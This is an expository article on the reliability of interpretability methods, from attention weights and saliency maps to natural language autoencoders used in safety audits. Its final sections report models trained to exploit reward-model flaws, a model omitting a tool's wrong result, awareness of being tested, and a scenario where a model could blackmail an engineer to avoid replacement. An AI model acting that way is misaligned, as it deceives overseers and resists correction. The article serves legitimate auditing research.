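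Suppose a classifier judges a film review negative and an attention or saliency map highlights "awful". If deleting "awful" turns the verdict positive, the word mattered. If the verdict stays negative, the highlight may be wrong, or the review may also contain "boring" and "terrible", either of which is enough to keep the verdict negative. Researchers therefore need a comparison, such as the effect of deleting a random word.

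Passing a test rules out only the error that the test can detect, and only for the inputs and changes that the researchers tried. The changes can also create sentences or activations that never occurred in training, and the network may respond to these differently than it does in normal use.

### Attention weights

An attention layer combines the vectors of several words into one. It gives each word $t$ a score, turns the scores into weights $\alpha_t$ with softmax, and uses them to average the words' vectors $h_t$:

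$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

Attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so they look like shares of responsibility. A reader who sees a weight of 0.7 on the word "waste" in a film review will probably conclude that this word was the main reason the model classified the review as negative.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's output, mostly using LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network that processes text word by word and carries information forward. These LSTMs had one attention layer just before the output. Current transformers have many layers, each with several sets of attention weights, so the route from a single weight to the output is much longer.

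Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with the gradient, which measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each word. They measured how well the two rankings agreed with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if there is no relation. For a recurrent network, τ averaged 0.37 to 0.40 on two sets of film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. For a simpler network that processed every word separately, it was 0.65 to 0.69 on the same three datasets. Jain and Wallace suspect that agreement is lower for the recurrent network because it mixes information from the whole text into each word's vector. A high weight at the position of "waste" may then draw on information from other words.

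They then shuffled each text's weights 100 times, without changing the words' vectors, and measured how much the output changed. In one negative review, the word "waste" originally had a large weight, but the typical change after shuffling was only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many other texts also had a large weight on one word but an output that shuffling hardly changed.

Finally, they searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For the same review, they found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and gave the same output. They often found such alternatives, even for texts with one dominant weight. The main exception was recognising diabetes in hospital records. When the network detected diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the output, probably because a few words were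 nearly conclusive when present.

Different attention weights that produce the same output are easy to find. Suppose the vectors of three words would contribute 3, 1 and −1 to the output if each had all the weight. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give a total of 1, and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0. The first attention map would highlight the first and third words, while the second would highlight only the middle word.

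Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attention weights instead of rearranging them. They set a weight to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1, so removing the first of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 leaves 0.67 and 0.33. Their networks sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings. Removing the highest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one, so the weights contained some information about importance. But removing the highest weight left the predicted class unchanged in the great majority of cases, even in networks whose last attention layer typically covered ten sentences or fewer.

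They next removed attention weights one at a time, from highest to lowest, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking of importance should need few removals. They compared this order with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. For every network that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In networks without such mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, which supports Jain and Wallace's explanation.

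This is a fairly lenient test, since the weights only have to rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, not the original words. It covers only text classification. Serrano and Smith don't claim that the gradient gives the best possible ranking, but the comparison is enough to show that the attention ranking was often far from the best one.

### The reply to Jain and Wallace

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the comparison with gradients but object to the search for alternative weights. A trained part of the network computes the attention weights, and the other parts learned to work with it. Jain and Wallace disconnected this part and searched for new weights separately for each text, so they didn't show that a trained network would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that an attention map can be one explanation among several, so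 finding another doesn't make it false.

They also checked whether the networks needed attention by giving every word an equal weight. On two news datasets, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. On the diabetes task, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. If equal weights work almost as well on a task, finding that shuffling the weights barely changes a network's output there is little evidence about attention in tasks that need it.

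In another experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the weights contain information useful outside the original network. They trained a simple classifier that processed each word without its context, and forced it to use weights from different sources. They also trained an adversary, a complete network that had to imitate the original's predictions while producing different attention weights. The table shows the simple classifier's F1 scores. SST and IMDb are the two sets of film reviews, and the anemia task also uses hospital records.

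| Source of the word weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights worked better than those the simple classifier learned itself, so they must reflect something about which words matter for the task. The adversary's weights worked much worse on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, anemia, its weights had stayed closer to the original ones.

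But the adversarial model is also evidence for Jain and Wallace's argument. It matched the original model's accuracy on all four datasets with clearly different attention, though the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found working text by text. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that researchers should therefore be cautious about treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction.

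In these recurrent networks, a high attention weight was not enough to show that a word drove the output, and accurate predictions did not validate the attention map shown with them. The adversary is a different network, so it doesn't prove that the original network's weights misrepresent how the original works. An attention map correctly shows how one layer combined its inputs. A developer who wants to call it the reason for an answer needs a removal test on the same network and the same kind of text.

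Training can also affect how well attention does on such a test, so a high attention weight can be better evidence in one network than in another of the same design. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained a network's attention to match the words that people had marked as expressing sentiment. To test faithfulness, they masked each word in turn to find the one that affected the network's confidence most, then checked how high that word ranked by attention. Ordinary attention did badly on one of their tasks, while the attention trained on people's markings was more faithful and improved the predictions.

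Average attention weights can also fail to show whether a language model followed an instruction. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied why a model sometimes writes a word after being told not to use it. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These averages cover many heads (the separate sets of attention weights within a layer), so they could hide a difference in a few of them. The paper describes attention weights as a sign of how information is routed, not of how the model uses it.

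### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours the parts of an input that supposedly mattered for the output, usually the pixels of an image. The basic method uses the gradient. If $S(x)$ is the score of the predicted class for an image $x$, the map is

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

For a network with two inputs that computes the score $S = 2x_1 - 3x_2$, the saliency map is (2, −3). Raising the first input by any amount raises the score by twice that amount, and raising the second lowers it by three times that amount. In a deep network, these values hold only for very small changes to the image.

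Other methods modify the gradient to produce clearer pictures. Gradient × input multiplies each value by the pixel's brightness. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline $\bar{x}$, such as a black image, to the actual image:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar{x} + a(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x}\, da$$

Guided backpropagation computes the gradient backwards through the network but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU. GradCAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map. Guided GradCAM multiplies this map by the one from guided backpropagation.

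Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that saliency methods should pass. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess on new images. If a method produced the same maps for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, its maps couldn't explain what the correctly trained network had learned about the relation between images and labels.

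The table shows what happened when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the coefficients.

| Method | Effect on the maps |
|---|---|
| Gradient, GradCAM | Changed clearly |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Positive and negative values changed, but the outline of the object stayed visible |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided GradCAM | Hardly changed |

Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. People usually expect a bird classifier to find its evidence at the bird's edges, so a map that highlights those edges looks plausible whatever the network has learned.

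Gradient × input gave mixed results because it multiplies the gradient by the image. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so even random gradients produce a map in the shape of the digit. Integrated gradients also multiplies by the image and has the same problem. A person comparing the maps could easily miss that positive and negative evidence had changed places.

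### Objections to the randomisation tests

Later work found that the results depend on how researchers run the tests. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that an earlier study showed integrated gradients passes if researchers compare signed rather than absolute values. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used tasks in which each image contained two objects but only one determined the label, and both the ordinary gradient and guided backpropagation passed.

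Binder and colleagues found a more basic problem with the usual test, which gives a method a good score if its maps before and after randomisation have little in common. Two maps of random dots have nothing in common, so a noisy method can score better than a clear one without being more faithful.

They also point out that a faithful map should not always change completely when layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the plain surface of a lake, the upper layers can't use it, whether their coefficients are trained or random, so a correct map should leave the lake blank in both cases. Some networks also have connections that bypass layers. In one such network, randomising a layer left many class scores similar, so the explanation should stay similar too.

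Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the image and found that guided backpropagation identified the regions that mattered for the output better than the ordinary gradient did. The randomisation tests had ranked the two methods in the opposite order, which makes those tests unsuitable for ranking methods. Some doubt about guided backpropagation remains, because Adebayo and colleagues saw almost no change even after randomising every layer, and intact lower layers can't explain that result.

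Researchers still use these tests as a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, randomises the layers of a new image classifier and reports that the classifier's maps change, as they should. But a map that passes may still not help a user answer their question.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a limit for methods that are "complete" and "linear", such as integrated gradients. In a complete method, the values given to the inputs add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the baseline. If there is only one input, its value must equal that difference. For example, $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 5x - 2x^2$ both equal 0 at a baseline of $x = 0$ and 2 at an actual input of $x = 2$, so the input gets a value of 2 in both cases. But at $x = 2$, a small increase in $x$ raises $f$ and lowers $g$.

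If the input were a loan applicant's savings and the output a credit score, the display would be the same in both cases, although saving more would raise one applicant's score and lower the other's. The number correctly describes the difference from the baseline, and misleads only if the applicant takes it as advice about what to change. The ordinary gradient would be 1 in one case and −3 in the other, but it describes only the effect of small changes.

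### Single neurons and random directions

Researchers often interpret an internal number by collecting the texts that give it the highest values and treating anything they all have in common as the number's meaning. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how this can go wrong in BERT, an early transformer. They studied the 768 values that BERT's last layer produces for each sentence, and called each value a neuron.

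For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking out objects such as a document or a business card. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had a clear and apparently well-supported interpretation.

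Two annotators examined the top ten sentences for 25 neurons to see how common this was. Both found a pattern in 80% of cases, but the patterns changed between datasets, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Both found a pattern in only 14% of random sets of ten sentences, so the annotators weren't simply inventing patterns.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then replaced the neurons with 33 random directions in activation space. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of them. BERT is unlikely to have learned a concept for each random direction, so a clear pattern in the top sentences is weak evidence that a neuron represents a concept. The result also fits the argument that coordinates of the running vector have no special status, since the 768 values are coordinates of this vector and not neurons inside a feed-forward block.

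Part of the explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest in any direction are likely to be near each other and share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the farthest sentences in one dataset have little to do with those in another. Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions along which certain words became steadily more or less frequent. They advise testing an interpretation on several datasets, which would have exposed the problem with neuron 221.

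### Interventions that activate a dormant pathway

Looking at the sentences that most strongly activate a feature shows only a correlation. For causal evidence, researchers use activation patching. They run a model on two inputs, copy an activation, or only its component along one direction, from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes accordingly. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find directions whose effects match a proposed algorithm.

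Makelov and colleagues showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. Their example is a network with three hidden neurons. The first and third copy the input, the second is always 0, and the output is twice the second plus the third. An input of 1 gives the activation (1, 0, 1) and the output 1, and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and the output 5. The first neuron has no connection to the output, so the input affects the output only through the third.

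Now a researcher tests the direction that weights the first and second neurons equally. The first neuron differs by 4 between the two runs, and the second does not differ. Copying only the component along this direction divides that difference of 4 between them, adding 2 to each. The activation (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The patch used a difference in the disconnected neuron to activate another neuron that is normally inactive. This changed the output exactly as if the researcher had found where the network stores its input, even though the network doesn't use the patched direction.

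Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the disconnected part of the direction and repeating the patch. In the example, this leaves only the second neuron, whose value is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears. If the effect had stayed about the same, that would have been evidence against an illusion. Looking for unusually large changes wouldn't help here, because the patch moved the activation by only about 2.8, half the normal distance between the two runs.

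*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports the same problem in a language model that had to complete a sentence with the right person's name. One direction in a feed-forward block reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching the entire block gave −8% on the same measure.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly. According to the reply, the definition also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, so the proposed checks can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves accept. The reply attributes the illusions found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated in the experiments.

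*Whose Effect Is It?* partly supports this reply. Patching the direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had a larger effect than patching everything at the same place, so a mismatch between part and whole doesn't by itself prove an illusion. Still, the reply doesn't resolve the problem in the three-neuron example. A successful patch shows that a direction can change the output, but to claim that the model normally uses it, a researcher also needs evidence that the relevant parts vary on ordinary inputs.

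### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies a language model's final output step to a middle layer. Developers can display the resulting tokens as the model's intermediate predictions. If $N$ is the final rescaling and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix, the probabilities at layer $\ell$ are

$$p_\ell^{\text{logit lens}} = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,N(h_\ell)\bigr)$$

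This assumes that middle layers arrange information the same way as the last one. Suppose an activation has only two values, and the unembedding matrix uses the first as the logit for "Danube" and the second as the logit for "Rhine". Ignoring the rescaling, a middle-layer activation of (1, 3) gives "Rhine" a probability of 0.88. But if the later layers always swap the two values, the final activation is (3, 1), and the model gives "Danube" a probability of 0.88. In a display, the model would seem to change its answer halfway through, although it had only stored the same information in a different order.

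Belrose, Furman and colleagues addressed this problem in 2023, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They add a trained translation for each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$:

$$p_\ell^{\text{tuned lens}} = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,N(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\bigr)$$

Training adjusts the translation to bring these probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. In the example, training would make the translation swap the two values, so the lens would show "Danube" at the middle layer. Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens came closer to the final probabilities than the logit lens, which gave poor results for some families of models. They also changed activations along the directions that most influenced the lens, and found that these directions tended to influence the model's output too.

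However, the translation could make an answer appear in the lens before the model has computed it. For example, a middle layer might contain only the information that the question is about Vienna and a river. If the translation learns that this combination usually leads to "Danube", the lens will show "Danube" at that layer. The tuned lens is therefore best described as a probe that estimates the model's final token from a middle layer. The directions that matter for the lens correlate with those that matter for the model, which makes the estimate more informative but doesn't prove that the model had already reached its prediction at that layer.

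If a model repeats a misconception, both lenses may show its probability rising from layer to layer. This rise shows only that the activations increasingly resemble those in the final layer, though a reader could mistake it for a careful weighing of evidence.

### Labels from sparse autoencoders

A single coordinate or neuron often has no clear meaning, so researchers also train a second network to find more interpretable components. A sparse autoencoder converts an activation $h$ into a much longer list of feature values $z$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activation from this list:

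$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

In a common version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on large feature values:

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The penalty, with strength $\lambda$, pushes the autoencoder to describe each activation with only a few features. A person or a language model reads the texts in which a feature has its highest values and writes a label for it, such as "rivers". A display could show this label as something the model under study was representing when it answered.

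Labeling a feature "rivers" implies that it is active when a text is about rivers and inactive otherwise. These two claims need separate tests. Suppose the feature is active in 100 passages, 60 of which are about rivers, and the whole collection contains 300 passages about rivers. The label is then right for 60% of the active cases, but the feature misses 80% of the passages about rivers. A user who sees no "rivers" label therefore can't conclude that the model has no information about a river.

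OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced an automatic test of neuron labels. One language model writes a label for a neuron, and a second step uses the label to predict how active the neuron will be at each token. The score measures how well the predictions match the real values. Most of the labels scored poorly. Researchers now use similar methods for autoencoder features. The choice of texts matters because, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found, a label based on the highest values may not fit the more common moderate ones.

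A high score for a feature's label can show that the label fits a pattern in the activations, but it doesn't show that training created the pattern. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran the equivalent of the randomisation test for saliency maps. They trained autoencoders on the activations of language models with random coefficients and scored the feature labels automatically. The scores were similar to those for trained models. Even a random network passes on some information about which words are in the text, and a feature can respond to that.

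The features an autoencoder learns also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that two autoencoders can learn considerably different features even if only their random starting values differ. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. A feature's label may still describe a real pattern, but a second autoencoder could break the same activation down into different features.

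Researchers can also use steering to test whether a feature affects the output as expected from its label. *AxBench* (2025) tested autoencoder features against other steering methods on Gemma 2 models and found that the features were not competitive. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better. For detecting whether a text contained a concept, the features also performed worse than simpler methods, such as using the difference between the average activations of texts with and without it.

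Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar result for probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They trained classifiers on autoencoder features for more than 100 datasets, including cases with few examples or wrong labels, where a short list of meaningful features should help most. These classifiers sometimes did better on a single dataset but had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes on the activations. A developer who wants to detect a known property is therefore likely to do at least as well with a probe. Autoencoders can still suggest properties nobody had thought to look for, but each suggested label needs to be tested on new texts. If the label is presented as a cause of the model's output, it also needs to be tested by intervening on the model.

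## Tests of systems that translate activations into words

A verbalizer is a language model that takes another model's activation as input and describes it in text. It writes whole sentences, whereas an autoencoder feature's label is usually only a few words long. This makes its output the easiest readout to read, but also easy to mistake for a record of what the other model was thinking.

### A description by a second model

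To use a verbalizer, researchers run the model they want to study (the target model) and save an activation. They give the verbalizer a prompt with a placeholder token and replace that token's vector with the activation. The verbalizer then writes text like any other language model, so two runs on the same activation can produce different descriptions.

Unlike the logit lens, a verbalizer puts a second network between the activation and the text. Like the tuned lens, it could produce "Danube" before the target model has computed it, and it can also draw on its own knowledge of geography. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, acknowledge that their verbalizer could infer more than the activation contains. They also can't tell which part of an activation led to a given description.

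### Training on known answers

In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues introduced activation oracles, which are verbalizers that answer questions about activations, such as whether a model is aware of being tested. Researchers train them on activations for which they know the right answer. In one example, a user asks an assistant to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The oracle receives activations from the conversation and a question about how the assistant engages the user. The correct answer is that it presents such paradoxes.

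An auditor can ask an oracle exactly what they want to know. But researchers can only train it on facts they can establish, so it has to generalise when asked about a hidden goal. The question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles with a simple recipe, rewording the questions shifted the scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

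In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) made four changes to the method to try to reduce both such hallucinations and vague answers. They describe the gains in capability as marginal, though the oracles became more convenient to use.

### Training on reconstruction

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic published in May 2026, don't need known answers. An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, called the explanation. The reconstructor receives only this text and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

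$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2\bigr], \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

Here AV is the activation verbalizer and AR the activation reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes explanations more likely if they lead to a smaller error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

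$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2\bigr]}$$

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$. If that error is 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which they cut off texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would use to predict what comes next, focusing on what it must be "thinking about". They then train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. Because Claude Opus 4.5 sees only the text, its summaries are guesses about another model's processing. The verbalizer keeps the style of these summaries.

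The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the study's NLAs, whose target models were Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

### What a good reconstruction shows

Suppose the verbalizer writes "a recipe for soup" whenever an activation comes from a text about the Danube, and "a football match" whenever it comes from a text about the Rhine. The reconstructor could learn this code and reproduce both activations, though both explanations are false. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, and that a text can do this while describing the activation wrongly.

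An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, similar to the soup example, gave natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for the small model Qwen2.5-7B a warm start on implausible statements. They reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as NLAs with a normal warm start, even though 99.3% of their statements were implausible. The method was somewhat robust to milder flaws in the warm start, such as irrelevant statements. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this as a sign that the cycle from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good. The paper also reports that linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

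Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor relies mostly on the words' meaning, not their exact form. This rules out a code in the choice of synonyms, but the explanations could still be false, because a false description such as "a recipe for soup" would keep its meaning in French.

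They also have evidence that explanations became more informative during training, because scores rose, though sometimes only slightly, on five tests where they could anticipate what an activation should encode. On a classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs for the open model Qwen3-8B and found that scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the explanations became worse at showing the technique behind a mathematical answer and the period in which a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. A higher FVE therefore doesn't guarantee a more useful explanation.

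### Editing an explanation to change the output

To test whether explanations are causally connected to the output, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA explanation mentioned a rabbit.

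The researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference $\Delta$ between the two resulting activations. They then added this difference to the target model's activation at the line break, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

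When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

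The result shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model's output. It is weaker evidence that the original explanation was correct, because a researcher could calculate a similar difference from two texts they wrote themselves, one about a rabbit and one about a mouse. As in the three-neuron example, an added direction can also change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

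Adding a "mouse" direction might also just make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and added the resulting difference vector at a single token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random vector, although the edit contained no instruction to give odd numbers. This is better evidence that the explanation described something the model used. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

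### False claims about the input

Some claims in an explanation are easy to check because they concern the input. For the couplet, the NLA produced the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract such claims from explanations and check them against the input. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed about the same throughout training.

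Claims about themes were true more often than claims about specific details. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Most false claims were similarly related to the text's subject. Claims that appeared in the explanations for several of a text's last ten tokens were also more likely to be true, so Anthropic's researchers give more weight to repeated themes than to single statements. But repetition isn't independent confirmation, because the same verbalizer writes every explanation and neighbouring activations contain much of the same information. A systematic error could therefore recur too.

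Deleting a true claim from an explanation made the reconstruction worse, on average, than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. This may help explain why training doesn't remove them. For example, a claim about an invented king can still help the reconstructor identify the right dynasty. The differences were too noisy to determine whether any single claim was true.

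Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by adding an extra reward in the last 50 training steps. A language model checked the verbalizer's claims against the text, and the verbalizer gained reward for true claims and lost it for false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges.

All these checks test claims about the input, which an auditor can already read. The claims that make a verbalizer worth using are about the model's internal processing, and there is no text to check them against. An NLA that describes the input accurately may still be wrong about the processing.

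### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, the explanations mentioned the language of the answer well before the model wrote in it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. In one transcript, the explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

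The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language. Anyone with access to the data can check this finding, so it doesn't depend on whether each explanation was accurate.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had given a different number. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. A separate method, which estimates how autoencoder features affect an output, also supported this. The explanations referred to deception too, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. However, their conclusion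 about deception is based mainly on the verbalizer's text.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test with a known answer. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score its responses, and one of its habits was to put chocolate in recipes. A second AI system had to find the motive behind these habits without access to the training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools.

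This is a clear improvement, but the audit still failed in most attempts. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the deceptive model, so it had already learned about the supposed flaws. This can help an auditor find out what the model has learned, but it also means that a mention of the flaws in an explanation doesn't prove that the activation behind a particular recipe represented them.

### Measuring awareness of being tested

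A model may behave better in a safety test if it recognises the test, so auditors want to detect that recognition even when the model's response doesn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each response and generated an explanation for each token. A language model judged whether each explanation indicated that the tested model recognised a test, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 examples. A transcript counted as test-aware if at least one of its 50 explanations met this criterion.

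By this measure, Opus 4.6 was test-aware in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour in coding and 26% from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The figure for real conversations on claude.ai was below 1%. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten, no response mentioned a test.

Nobody can look up what the model "believed", so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as it should under three manipulations:

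| Manipulation | Expected effect on measured awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare tests with real use | Higher on tests | Generally higher on tests |
| Add or subtract a direction for "this is a test" in the activations | Higher when added, lower when subtracted | As expected on all six tests |
| Rewrite test prompts to look more realistic | Lower | Lower or equal on all eleven tests, though several differences were within the noise |

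These results support using the measure to compare conditions, but they don't show whether the explanations reflect a belief about being tested or only describe text that looks like a test. For example, the judge counted the explanation "Consistent with swebench task format" as a sign of awareness. A verbalizer that only recognised test formats would also mention testing less often for real conversations and rewritten prompts. The added direction came from a prompt that said the model was being tested, so the verbalizer may just have detected that content.

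In one test, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, which allows a partial check of the NLA measure. The measure was lower than the rate of written suspicion, partly because 50 random tokens can miss a short passage in a long response. But even explanations for tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it, so a lack of test-related explanations is poor evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test.

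The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers pick. If each explanation had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, about 22% of transcripts would count as test-aware with 50 tokens, and about 5% with 10. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule arbitrary and warn that a figure of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

### Information beyond the input text

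Privileged information is information that an observer can get from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. A verbalizer may seem to reveal such information when it has only recovered the prompt and answered from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), using two methods that predate NLAs. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a verbalizer on questions with known answers, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model that has not been trained for this task.

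The researchers used questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. For comparison, they gave the same models the original text and the question, without any activations. The table shows the average accuracy in six categories.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Answering from the text alone worked as well as or better than using either verbalizer, so success on these questions doesn't show that a verbalizer conveys privileged information. The researchers also trained a model to recover the prompt from the activations. Answers based on the recovered prompt were about as accurate as LIT's in most categories.

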